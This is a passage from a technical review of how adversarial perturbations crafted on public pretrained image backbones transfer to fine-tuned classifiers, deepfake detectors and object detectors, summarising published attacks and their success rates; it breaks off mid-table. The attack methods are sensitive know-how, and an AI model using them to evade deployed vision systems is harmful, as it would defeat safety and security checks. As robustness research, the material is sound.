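The 64.48% is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with these perturbations in one attempt per image. An image counts as a success if any of its 60 to 80 perturbed versions fools the target, but an attacker can't know which version will work without trying them on the target. If each of 60 versions had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed for about 70% of images. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows how the best-of-many rate can be high even when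 transfer from every single source is weak.

Half of the sources in that last row also share the target's pretraining. Their architecture differs from the target's, so they can't share its weights, but they may have learned from the same ImageNet photographs or the same faces. The test therefore rules out shared weights as the reason for these successes, but not shared pretraining data.

### How shared data can cause transfer

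*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of transfer between networks that share no weights. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over images. A useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for every image. Otherwise it is non-robust. If the average is 0.3 on clean images and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, it becomes −0.2, and the feature now points to the wrong class.

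Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, robust or not, so networks trained on similar images are likely to learn some of the same non-robust features.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. For each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they picked a wrong class by a fixed rule, so that all images of one class got the same wrong label.
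2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose the wrong class.
3. They trained a new classifier on the perturbed images with the wrong labels.
4. They tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

The new classifier got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Relying on the visible content of the training images would have led it to wrong answers, so it must have learned about the correct classes from the perturbations. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the result was 64.4%.

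Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images perturbed in this way with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that ordinary ResNet-50 perturbations fooled most often. This is a correlation across only five architectures, but we would expect it if perturbations transfer through features that both networks can learn.

### Perturbations that don't transfer

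Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some perturbations contain no such features. He trained eleven ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and searched for perturbations that fooled the first network but not the other ten. With a perturbation budget of 8, these fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained ResNet-18 choose the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations.

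When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment, a classifier trained on ordinary PGD images correctly classified 23.7% of the unaltered test images, while one trained on images with his specially constructed perturbations managed 2.5%. In their response, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such perturbations exist and said they had never claimed that non-robust features were the only cause of vulnerability. They also pointed out that the result supports their account of transfer, since the perturbations that a new network learned nothing from also failed to fool it.

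In Nakkiran's experiment, 52.1% of the perturbations transferred between ResNet-18 networks that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. To count, a perturbation had to produce one particular wrong class. The deepfake study didn't test pairs of this kind. None of Nakkiran's pairs shared starting weights, so his experiment can't show how much sharing them would have raised the rate.

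### Why different weights can have the same weakness

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for adversarial vulnerability in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Changing the network's activations along one feature's direction therefore also changes how strongly other features are represented, and an attacker can use this interference.

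They worked it out for a small linear network. If vᵢ is the direction for class i, the best perturbation for turning class j into class k changes the inputs belonging to class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

The best perturbation depends only on how the directions lie relative to one another. A second network with a rotated version of the same arrangement has different weights but the same products, and therefore the same best perturbation.

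The training data determine how similarly networks arrange their features. None of the small networks tested shared weights. When their inputs were independent, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When the links connected all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

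Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on real photographs, using five random seeds, and found similar overlaps between class directions each time. These directions belong to the final classification layer, which detector builders discard. The account can explain transfer to a detector only if it also holds for the backbone's own features, and the evidence for that is preliminary.

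### Is it enough to share the images?

Perturbations may transfer poorly between networks trained on the same images if the networks learned different tasks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary training on labels with three self-supervised methods. Perturbations transferred well between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 when all of these networks were trained on labels. They transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. The paper concludes that the training method matters much more than the architecture.

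This seems to conflict with the AutoAttack results on deepfake classifiers, where architecture mattered more than pretraining. However, the deepfake classifiers were all fully fine-tuned on the same kind of task, which may have reduced the differences from pretraining. The self-supervised networks only had a simple classification layer added on top. The comparison suggests that perturbations made on an ImageNet classifier could transfer poorly to a detector with a self-supervised backbone, even if that backbone learned from ImageNet photographs.

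Non-robust features can't explain all transfer either. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, is meant to stop the network from relying on these features. If they were the only cause of transfer, perturbations should transfer poorly between adversarially trained classifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found the opposite. Perturbations transferred between these classifiers, which were sensitive to similar parts of an image even when their architectures differed. Ordinary classifiers in the same tests had almost no sensitivity in common, and transfer between them was weak. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarially trained networks rely on visible parts of objects that many other networks also use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are related, so a perturbation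 that looks like noise may still act on something meaningful.

### From faked faces to object detectors

The non-robust feature explanation fits the earlier finding that perturbations made on VGG-16 damage detectors with quite different backbones, because most of those backbones learned from the same ImageNet photographs. The effect sizes for deepfake classifiers are less likely to apply to object detectors.

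A deepfake classifier makes one yes-or-no decision, and the traces it looks for can be faint, so a small perturbation may hide them more easily than it would hide a car or a dog. Many of these classifiers were also weak outside the kind of fake they had trained on. On a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%, the single-type classifiers averaged 93.1% on their own kind of fake, but all 60 classifiers averaged only 75.3% on the full mixture. They may have recognised some fakes so narrowly that any change would have reversed the decision. Mamede and colleagues had no random-noise control. This matters more for the overall success rates than for the comparisons between matching and non-matching pairs, because noise should affect both kinds of pair alike.

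Each of the 60 configurations was trained only once, with the same random seed. If one run happened to produce an unusually vulnerable classifier, that could be mistaken for an effect of its backbone, pretraining or data. Leaving out any one backbone or training set did not change which effects were largest, so no single group produced the pattern. However, only repeated training could show how much the figures vary by chance.

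The biggest difference from the detector case is that both source and target here had been fine-tuned to spot fakes, so they shared a task as well as whatever they inherited. An attacker who has only the original ImageNet classifier lacks that advantage. Mamede and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning doesn't erase the sensitivities a network inherits from pretraining, but they didn't make perturbations on the pretrained networks themselves.

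## How much of the transfer survives fine-tuning?

Most of the transfer between classifiers can survive even when fine-tuning changes every weight, if the attack distorts the original backbone's features at a suitable depth. For detectors, there is much less evidence, and the measured losses are smaller. Five studies attacked a public backbone and tested the perturbations on networks fine-tuned from it. All five tested classification, but only two report results for detection and segmentation.

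### When the backbone stays frozen

If developers freeze the backbone and train only new final layers, the fine-tuning term in the earlier derivation is zero. An attack can then fail only if it changes features that the new layers ignore, or if it makes too small a change to the features they use.

Arakelyan and colleagues ran the largest test, on classification only. They took 21 public backbones, all pretrained with self-supervised methods, and trained 352 classifiers from them. The classifiers differed in three ways:

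- The dataset was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford Flowers or Oxford Pets.
- Either one or three new layers followed the backbone.
- Training either changed all the weights or left the backbone frozen.

Each target was tested on perturbations made on the other classifiers built from the same backbone, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. When the target's backbone was frozen, these perturbations did almost as much damage as white-box attacks.

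In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) took on the harder problem of making a universal perturbation, the same for every image, without knowing the target's task or dataset. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a generator to turn a fixed sample of random noise into the perturbation. Its loss pushes the features of perturbed images away from those of clean ones and rewards changes to fine texture.

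The attacks targeted 14 ResNet-18 backbones pretrained on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 10, and were tested on classifiers that added one new layer to the frozen backbone. Their average success rate was between 67% and 83%, depending on the backbone. However, the classifiers were right on only 61% to 66% of clean images from STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so many of their decisions may have been easy to overturn.

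Before AdvEncoder, Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed a universal attack that raises the activations of a backbone's early layers, and tested it on ten downstream tasks. If F(x + δ) is the output of an early layer, the attack optimizes a single δ to make ‖F(x + δ)‖² as large as possible across many images. Zhou and colleagues ran three versions of it against six backbones on STL-10. It succeeded 25% to 54% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for AdvEncoder on the same backbones. The backbones were frozen, so fine-tuning can't explain this gap.

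Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, tried to force one particular wrong answer. The attacker picks a "threat image" xₜ and trains a generator to make every perturbed image x′ resemble it in the backbone's features:

minimise 2‖b(x′) − b(xₜ)‖ + ‖x′ − x‖

The first term matches the features, and the second keeps the perturbation small. If the features of the perturbed image and the threat image matched exactly, any new layers on top of the frozen backbone would give both images the same output, whatever the task. The attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the perturbed image the same class as the threat image, so general damage from noise is unlikely to explain its success.

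Lei and colleagues used ten ResNet-18 backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10, not ImageNet, and tested classification and image retrieval. The attack succeeded against classifiers of animal photographs 98% of the time when its generator had trained on animal photographs, but only 61% of the time when the generator had trained on CIFAR-10. An attack can therefore lose much of its strength on images unlike those its generator trained on, even if the backbone hasn't changed.

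### When builders add small adapters

Many developers now freeze the pretrained weights and train a small number of extra ones. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, compared two such methods with full fine-tuning. LoRA adds a small trained correction to the weights of a transformer's attention layers, while AdaptFormer adds small trainable layers alongside the transformer's fully connected layers. Both change the features, so the fine-tuning term is no longer zero, but we expect it to be smaller than after full fine-tuning.

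The main experiments used ViT-Base, a 12-layer vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet in three ways. AugReg trains it on labels, like an ordinary ImageNet classifier. DINO and MAE are self-supervised. DINO learns to produce similar features for different views of the same image, and MAE learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned each version on ten classification datasets.

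Their own attack makes a separate perturbation for each image. It measures distortion token by token, where a token is the list of features for one patch of the image:

s = average over tokens t of cos( F(x′)ₜ, F(x)ₜ )

A lower s means more distortion. The attack chooses its layers as it goes:

1. Attack the first layer for three steps.
2. If s falls below 0.25, keep this perturbation and stop.
3. Otherwise, start again and attack layers 4 to 12 together.
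4. Find the four layers with the lowest s, and attack only those from a new random start.

Zheng and colleagues compared it with neural representation distortion (Naseer and colleagues' feature-space attack) and Ban and Dong's early-layer attack. The table gives the average percentage of images that the fine-tuned classifiers got wrong when the perturbation budget was 10.

| Attack | Pretraining | AdaptFormer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
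|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural representation distortion | AugReg | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| Neural representation distortion | DINO | 94.6 | 91.4 | 82.5 |
| Neural representation distortion | MAE | 90.4 | 73.0 | 71.4 |
| Early-layer attack | AugReg | 47.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Early-layer attack | DINO | 56.7 | 48.7 | 23.0 |
| Early-layer attack | MAE | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.7 |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | AugReg | 95.2 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
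| Downstream Transfer Attack | DINO | 95.9 | 94.3 | 88.1 |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | MAE | 94.9 | 95.6 | 94.8 |

Full fine-tuning gave more protection than AdaptFormer in most rows, but often only slightly more. The AugReg rows are the most relevant to detectors built on ImageNet classifiers, because AugReg is the only one of the three methods that trains on labels. In those rows, full fine-tuning gave no protection against two of the three attacks.

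The early-layer attack worked on almost every image when the backbone came from MAE, but on DINO backbones its success rate fell by more than half when full fine-tuning replaced AdaptFormer. Zheng and colleagues found that the layers they could distort most were the first three for MAE, the seventh to ninth for DINO, and the last two for AugReg. An early-layer attack therefore targets the most vulnerable layers in MAE but misses them in DINO and AugReg.

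These percentages include images that the classifier would have got wrong without any attack. That matters little on easy datasets. Under the early-layer attack, for example, the fully fine-tuned DINO classifier got only 4% of STL-10 images wrong. The error rate under the same attack was 50% on a dataset of aircraft models, but some of those errors would probably have happened without the attack.

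### Does it matter what the network learns next?

The fine-tuning images can matter a great deal. These are the results for DINO backbones on STL-10, whose everyday photographs resemble ImageNet's, and on SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | Dataset | AdaptFormer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural representation distortion | STL-10 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
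| Neural representation distortion | SVHN | 85.2 | 62.6 | 13.7 |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | STL-10 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | SVHN | 90.3 | 78.0 | 37.1 |

Full fine-tuning removed most of the transfer when the new task was reading house numbers, but almost none when it was classifying the everyday photographs in STL-10. This may be because a network has to change more to read digits than to recognise another set of animals and vehicles. COCO's photographs look more like STL-10's than like house numbers, so training a detector on them might leave much of the transfer intact.

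However, the AugReg backbone showed the opposite pattern on SVHN. Under the Downstream Transfer Attack, the fully fine-tuned classifier misclassified 90% of images, compared with 82% for LoRA and 77% for AdaptFormer. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't always protect a classifier, even on unfamiliar images. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how far the weights or features had moved, which might have explained the difference.

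Larger models may lose more of the transfer. In a comparison of fully fine-tuned AugReg models on four datasets, the attack caused errors on 93% of images for the small model, 88% for ViT-Base and 75% for the large model. ViT-Base averaged 95% on the same datasets in the main experiments, so differences of a few points between sizes mean little.

### Why do some attacks fail after full fine-tuning?

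Arakelyan and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion about full fine-tuning. They found that fully fine-tuning the target sharply weakened perturbations made on other classifiers built from the same backbone. Knowing the target's dataset or number of new layers hardly helped against these targets. Full fine-tuning weakened the backbone attack much less. This attack maximises the cosine distance between clean and perturbed features on the original backbone, and on average it was more effective than nearly all the attacks made on fine-tuned copies.

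The derivation suggests one reason. If J is the original backbone's Jacobian, fine-tuning changes it to J + A in the attacker's copy and to J + B in the target. A perturbation δ then shifts their features by

(J + A)δ in the copy

(J + B)δ in the target

The two shifts differ by (B − A)δ. If the attacker uses the original backbone instead, the difference is Bδ. If A and B are equally large and unrelated, B − A is about √2, or 1.4, times as large as either, so the copy approximates the target less well than the original backbone does. The copy could be the better approximation if both networks were fine-tuned on similar data, because A and B might then be alike and mostly cancel.

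The two attacks also use different losses. Arakelyan and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned copies through their class labels and the original backbone through its features, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of using the original weights from the benefit of attacking features. Running the cosine attack on the fine-tuned copies as well would separate the two.

They also measured the entropy of each target's predictions, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. On clean images, frozen and fully fine-tuned targets had almost the same entropy. After the attacks, the difference between them was very large, with an F-statistic of 1,238.7. (This statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them, and is around 1 when the grouping makes no difference.) Whether the attacker's copy had a frozen backbone made no clear difference, with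 an F-statistic of 0.5. Freezing the target's backbone evidently matters more than freezing the attacker's, although entropy measures confidence, not correctness.

The strong results after full fine-tuning come from attacks on the original backbone's features. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six of their ten backbones on STL-10 and repeated their targeted attack. The average success rate across the six fell only from 99.9% to 97.2%. Most of the drop came from one backbone, pretrained with ReSSL, where success fell from 99.6% to 84.3%.

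These six may overstate the attack's success. The four backbones without a fine-tuning result include the three that were hardest to attack on STL-10 even when frozen. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the success rates against those three were 73%, 74% and 88%. STL-10 also has only 5,000 labelled training images, compared with about 118,000 in COCO. Lei and colleagues think the attack survived because the pretrained weights barely changed, but they don't report the size of the change.

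Zhou and colleagues report that AdvEncoder remained highly effective after they fully fine-tuned a backbone pretrained with MoCo v2+, another self-supervised method, on each of four classification datasets. They had seen weaker universal perturbations fail after fine-tuning. These could move an image out of its class in the original feature space, but fine-tuning then shifted the boundaries between classes, and the network labelled the image correctly again. AdvEncoder is therefore designed to push images so far past the original boundary that a modest shift during fine-tuning doesn't return them to their original class.

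Ordinary fine-tuning isn't meant to remove inherited weaknesses. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) studies fine-tuning as a defence and argues that existing defences fail partly because the new training data differ from the pretraining data.

### Knowing the weights or knowing everything else

Arakelyan and colleagues also asked whether knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker more than knowing everything about how the target was trained. They trained pairs of classifiers from one ResNet-50 backbone, which had been pretrained with a self-supervised method called SwAV. The two classifiers in each pair had the same dataset, new layers and kind of fine-tuning, and differed only in batch size, the number of images that training processes at once. They used one classifier as the target and the other to simulate an attacker who knew everything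 except the target's final weights. The backbone attack simulated an attacker who knew only the pretrained weights.

On average, attacking the backbone worked at least as well as attacking the matching classifier. But both classifiers in each pair were fine-tuned from the same SwAV weights, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the weights also benefited from them. The test shows that a closely matched copy adds little to the original backbone, but not how well an attacker would do without that backbone. Measuring that would require matching classifiers fine-tuned from a second backbone, pretrained in the same way from a different random initialization.

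The main experiments also do not measure how much transfer would remain without shared weights, because the target shared its source's backbone in all 20,000 comparisons.

The claim that these attacks beat black-box methods rests on a comparison with Square, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that bring the target model closer to an error. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed Square only ten queries per image, although they note that black-box methods commonly need between 1,000 and 100,000. Square might have done much better with more queries.

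Their transfer rates also include images that the target would have misclassified without the attack. Average rates for individual backbones on CIFAR-10 range from 48% to 90%, and the highest are for backbones pretrained to colour grey images. Random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so the networks with the highest rates were about as accurate as guessing when attacked. Without their accuracy on unperturbed images, we can't tell how many of the errors the attack caused.

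Lei and colleagues tested frozen targets that shared no weights with the source. They trained a generator on one backbone and used it against eight others, all ResNet-18s pretrained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. The average success rate was between 56% and 81%, depending on the source. Attacks transferred almost perfectly between some pairs of backbones, but for one pair they succeeded only 4% of the time. The success rate was 97% against fine-tuned copies of the source's own backbone, although that test used STL-10. Shared architecture and pretraining images can therefore account for a good deal of transfer, even for a targeted attack, but shared weights seem to have made transfer stronger and more reliable here.

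### What detector training changes

Detector training differs from the classifier experiments in several ways, some of which preserve the original backbone and some of which change it.

Detectron2, Meta's popular detection library, keeps Ren and colleagues' practice of freezing the earliest layers. In a ResNet, it freezes the first convolutional layer and the first group of blocks by default. Up to that depth, the detector and the original classifier compute identical features from identical inputs, so an attack that distorts those features in the classifier distorts them identically in the detector. However, the experiments on VGG-16 showed that the perturbation budget limits how far an attacker can distort early features.

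Many detectors also keep the ImageNet settings for batch normalisation. This step rescales each channel a with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ estimated from training images:

output = γ(a − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are learned values. Detector training uses large images, so a graphics processor may hold only a few at once, which makes new estimates of μ and σ unreliable. Builders therefore often fix all four values. A perturbation that raises a by 1 then raises the output by γ/σ in both networks. If training doubled σ instead, the same perturbation would have half the effect at that point.

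Fine-tuning may also use a lower learning rate for the backbone than for the new layers. The original DETR used 0.00001 for its backbone and 0.0001 for its transformer. ViTDet, a detector built on a plain vision transformer, lowers the rate layer by layer. In the ViT-Base version, each layer's rate is 0.7 times that of the layer above it, so the first of the 12 layers learns at about 1.4% of the head's rate (0.7¹²). Early features should therefore change least, although many small updates can still add up.

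Long training works against transfer because it gives even a backbone with a low learning rate time to move far from its pretrained weights. A common short schedule goes through COCO's training images about 12 times, while ViTDet's standard schedule goes through them 100 times. The ViTDet schedule therefore involves nearly 12 million image presentations, compared with 5,000 for one pass through STL-10's labelled images.

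Image resolution can change a network's features without changing its weights. Detectors usually take larger images than ImageNet classifiers, so an object covers more positions of the feature map, and training adapts the filters to that scale. ViTDet also restricts most attention layers to separate windows of the image, whereas the original transformer lets every patch exchange information with every other, so the two networks would produce different features even with identical weights.

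### Detectors and segmentation networks built from the attacked backbone

Zheng and colleagues tested their perturbations on a ViTDet detector fine-tuned on COCO from an MAE-pretrained ViT-Base. For segmentation, they used a UPerNet model fine-tuned on ADE20K from the same kind of backbone.

| Attack | COCO detection (mAP) | COCO detection (AP50) | ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 72.1 | 48.1 |
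| Neural representation distortion | 45.8 | 66.0 | 24.0 |
| Early-layer attack | 35.7 | 54.3 | 17.5 |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | 35.6 | 53.9 | 15.5 |

The strongest attack removed 31% of the detector's mAP and 68% of the segmentation network's mIoU. The same attack made classifiers fully fine-tuned from MAE err on 95% of images. The detection attack covered only part of each image, so its smaller effect does not show that detectors resist inherited perturbations better.

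Zheng and colleagues perturbed only a 448-by-448-pixel region in the upper-left corner when attacking detection, because detectors often pad images to a common size and perturbing the padding would be pointless. ViTDet normally takes a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel input. If they perturbed the region at that scale, the attack covered less than a fifth of the input, and many objects lay entirely outside it. The segmentation attack covered 512 by 512 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on ADE20K. Detection may therefore have suffered a smaller loss than segmentation because the attack covered a smaller area, and an attack on the whole image could do considerably more damage.

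The early-layer attack did almost as well as the Downstream Transfer Attack against the detector, although it used the same perturbation for every image. Both exploit MAE's early layers, which ViTDet's training changes most slowly. Neural representation distortion targeted the eighth layer and removed only 11% of the mAP. This fits the idea that transfer survives best where training changes the backbone least, but MAE's early layers were also the easiest to distort before fine-tuning, which could also explain the difference. There was also no random-noise control.

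Zhou and colleagues tested the convolutional case by fine-tuning a Mask R-CNN on COCO from a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo v2. They attacked it with AdvEncoder, whose generator they trained on ImageNet photographs, and report that the attack succeeded against both detection and segmentation. This is close to an attacker downloading the pretrained weights a detector was fine-tuned from, except that MoCo v2, unlike an ImageNet classifier, learns from images without labels.

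These results contrast with the small loss of the DenseCLIP detector discussed earlier. The attack on CLIP disturbed the match between images and captions, whereas these attacks disturb the backbone's features directly. That difference may explain the contrast, since the budgets were similar (8 for CLIP and 10 for ViTDet), but the backbones, pretraining and detectors also differed.

Neither of the two detection tests used a backbone pretrained on ImageNet labels or varied the length of training or the number of frozen layers. A more direct test would be to save a detector's weights at regular intervals during COCO training and try the same perturbations on each saved version. Repeating the training with different numbers of frozen layers would show whether the surviving transfer comes from those layers.

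## What happens when the target was trained from scratch?

A network trained from scratch inherits no weights from an ImageNet classifier and hasn't learned from ImageNet's photographs. If a perturbation made on the classifier harms such a network much less than it harms a fine-tuned network with the same architecture, something about the pretraining is probably the reason. One study has made this comparison for classifiers, but no published study appears to have made it for object detectors.

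### One perturbation, two kinds of classifier

In *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on seven datasets. Six are existing photograph collections: Pets, NICO, Flowers, Cars, Food and CIFAR-10. They made the seventh, Alphabet, by shifting the 26 English letters around and adding random noise. It has 1,000 training images per letter. For each dataset, they trained one classifier from scratch and fine-tuned two from ImageNet weights. Partial fine-tuning changed only the final layer, and full fine-tuning changed every layer.

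To test whether the fine-tuned classifiers had inherited a weakness, the researchers made a universal perturbation on the original ImageNet classifier, using a generator to find a single pattern that pushes most images towards one chosen class. They added this pattern to the test images of every dataset except Alphabet, and gave the images to the fully fine-tuned classifiers and the ones trained from scratch. They measured the decline ratio, which is the share of its clean accuracy that a classifier loses. For example, a fall from 80% to 20% is a decline ratio of 75%.

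The pattern clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned classifiers but had almost no effect on those trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues call the latter effect trivial and plot the ratios as bars, but don't give the values in the text.

Both kinds of target used the same architecture, so a matching architecture was not enough for transfer here. The ImageNet pretraining probably made the difference, but we can't tell from this experiment which part of it mattered. Pretraining gave the fine-tuned classifiers both the source's weights and indirect exposure to ImageNet's photographs, and the classifiers trained from scratch had neither. Separating the two effects would again require a second ImageNet classifier, trained from a different random initialization.

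The fine-tuned classifiers may also have been more sensitive to any strong pattern. Random noise of the same size or a universal perturbation made on an unrelated network would have tested this, but Zhang and colleagues report neither. They also don't state the budget of the universal perturbation, so we can't compare it with the budgets of 8 and 16 in most of the detector experiments.

### Two more comparisons with random weights

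*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) helps separate the effect of the weights from other effects of pretraining. It compared pairs of medical image classifiers that both started from ImageNet weights with pairs that both started from random weights. Perturbations transferred better between the pretrained classifiers.

Two pretrained classifiers with the same architecture start from identical weights, whereas the randomly initialized classifiers each started from different weights. That alone could have made the pretrained pairs more alike. But pretraining also increased transfer between classifiers with different architectures, which can't start from the same weights. The paper concludes that identical starting weights are probably not the only cause, and that the networks may retain some of the same ImageNet features. This agrees with the results for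 deepfake classifiers, which Mamede and colleagues relate to earlier evidence that fine-tuned networks inherit non-robust features.

In the medical study, the source and target models were both trained on the medical task, so the source had more in common with the target than an ImageNet classifier would.

*Renofeation* (2020) covers that second kind of attacker, who makes the perturbations on the public pretrained network. Its defence starts the new classifier from random weights but still uses the pretrained network to guide training. With a third of the training data, attacks succeeded 5% to 16% of the time across five datasets. The paper reports much higher success rates against DELTA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the new network's features close to the pretrained ones. A network can therefore learn something from a pretrained model without inheriting most of its weaknesses, at least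 for this attack.

### How easily can each classifier be fooled directly?

Zhang and colleagues also ran white-box attacks, which measure how fragile each classifier is but not whether perturbations transfer to it. They used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.5. These are the accuracies before and after the attack, in percent:

| Dataset | From scratch | Partial fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
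| Pets | 60.6 → 40.2 | 86.5 → 3.4 | 89.8 → 15.7 |
| NICO | 81.3 → 53.5 | 91.0 → 10.3 | 94.3 → 28.3 |
| Flowers | 61.3 → 56.0 | 88.0 → 8.2 | 92.0 → 27.9 |
| Cars | 74.5 → 53.6 | 41.9 → 0.1 | 81.3 → 18.6 |
| Food | 74.5 → 28.2 | 58.6 → 0.7 | 78.9 → 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 → 57.3 | 78.5 → 0.0 | 95.5 → 1.3 |
| Alphabet | 100.0 → 99.9 | 59.6 → 0.0 | 99.9 → 2.9 |

The classifiers trained from scratch kept the most accuracy on every dataset, and partial fine-tuning always gave the worst result. But on Pets and Flowers, the from-scratch classifiers were about 30 points less accurate to begin with. A classifier that has learned less may respond less to small changes, and the decline ratio can't correct for that.

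This problem doesn't arise on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, where training from scratch and full fine-tuning gave almost the same clean accuracy. The attack still left a very large gap between the two methods on both datasets. CIFAR-10 was also one of the six datasets used to test the universal perturbation, so lower clean accuracy can't explain the from-scratch classifier's resistance to it on that dataset.

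These results come from a perturbation budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, which limits how far they apply to attacks on detectors. That budget is a sixteenth of the smaller one in most transfer experiments, and less than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. When Zhang and colleagues raised the budget to 2, PGD reduced the from-scratch classifiers' accuracy to 5.5% on Pets and 1.1% on CIFAR-10.

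PGD also seems to have missed many perturbations that would have worked. With a budget of only 0.5, AutoAttack, the stronger set of attacks, lowered accuracy on Pets to 5.6% for the from-scratch classifier and 1.0% for the fully fine-tuned one. The advantage of training from scratch also shrank on most of the other datasets, and it reversed on Flowers, where the from-scratch classifier kept 3.5% accuracy and the fine-tuned one 11.4%. PGD had left the from-scratch Flowers classifier with 39.3% accuracy at four times the budget, so that classifier had looked robust largely because PGD was a weak attack.

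Zhang and colleagues write that the fine-tuned classifiers did worse than those trained from scratch on every measure, but their results contain two exceptions, Flowers under AutoAttack and Food under FGSM with a budget of 2. On the two datasets where both classifiers had equal clean accuracy, the fine-tuned one did worse under AutoAttack. Accuracy under that attack on CIFAR-10 was 18.6% for the from-scratch classifier and 0.4% for the fine-tuned one, and on Alphabet it was 99.7% and 0%.

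### Are the fragile features there from the start?

If fine-tuned classifiers inherit their weaknesses from the ImageNet classifier, their features should still resemble its features. Zhang and colleagues checked this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted combinations of two networks' features that correlate most strongly with each other. It then repeats the search for further combinations, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. This average doesn't depend on how each network orders its features.

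On most datasets, the fully fine-tuned classifier was more similar to the ImageNet classifier than to the one trained from scratch, even though the fine-tuned and from-scratch classifiers had learned the same task from the same images. Those two were more alike in the first group of blocks than over all four groups together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early layers learn edges and simple textures from either ImageNet or the target dataset.

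These correlations describe features on images, not how the features respond to a perturbation. In the earlier derivation, transfer depends on the networks' Jacobians, which can differ even when the networks have similar features on clean images. The similarity makes inheritance plausible but doesn't show that inheritance causes the damage.

Zhang and colleagues next tested when the weakness appears. For each finished Alphabet classifier, they made a universal perturbation that caused it to report one chosen letter, then tried that perturbation on the same classifier at earlier stages of training. The fine-tuned classifier's perturbation worked very well from the first training batches. Random guessing would pick the chosen letter only about 4% of the time, so an untrained network's random errors alone don't explain this result. The from-scratch classifier's perturbation was much less effective.

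The fine-tuned classifier had seen very few letters after only a few batches, so it probably didn't learn the features behind this weakness from them. But this is only indirect evidence that it inherited those features, because the perturbation was made on the finished fine-tuned classifier, not the ImageNet one. Alphabet is also the only dataset missing from the direct transfer test.

The two perturbations also looked different. The one for the fine-tuned classifier resembled noise, yet the classifier labeled it an A with 100% confidence when it was shown without an underlying image. To fool the classifier trained from scratch, the generator had to draw visible parts of the chosen letter.

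The fine-tuned classifiers were also more fragile on datasets that differed more from ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions of two datasets' features in the pretrained network. When the discrepancy exceeded 1.0, the white-box decline ratio was close to 100%. Only CIFAR-10 and Alphabet had ratios that high.

This need not conflict with the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, in which full fine-tuning on house numbers removed most of the transfer from a DINO backbone. They made their perturbations on the original backbone, while Zhang and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned classifier. Fine-tuning can make a network easier to fool while also changing which perturbations fool it.

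### Detectors that reach the same accuracy either way

A comparison between detectors could avoid the problem of unequal clean accuracy. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár trained the same Mask R-CNN on COCO from random weights and from ImageNet weights. The table shows the box score on COCO's averaged measure for five lengths of training:

| Training steps | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-101, from scratch | ResNet-101, pretrained |
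|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
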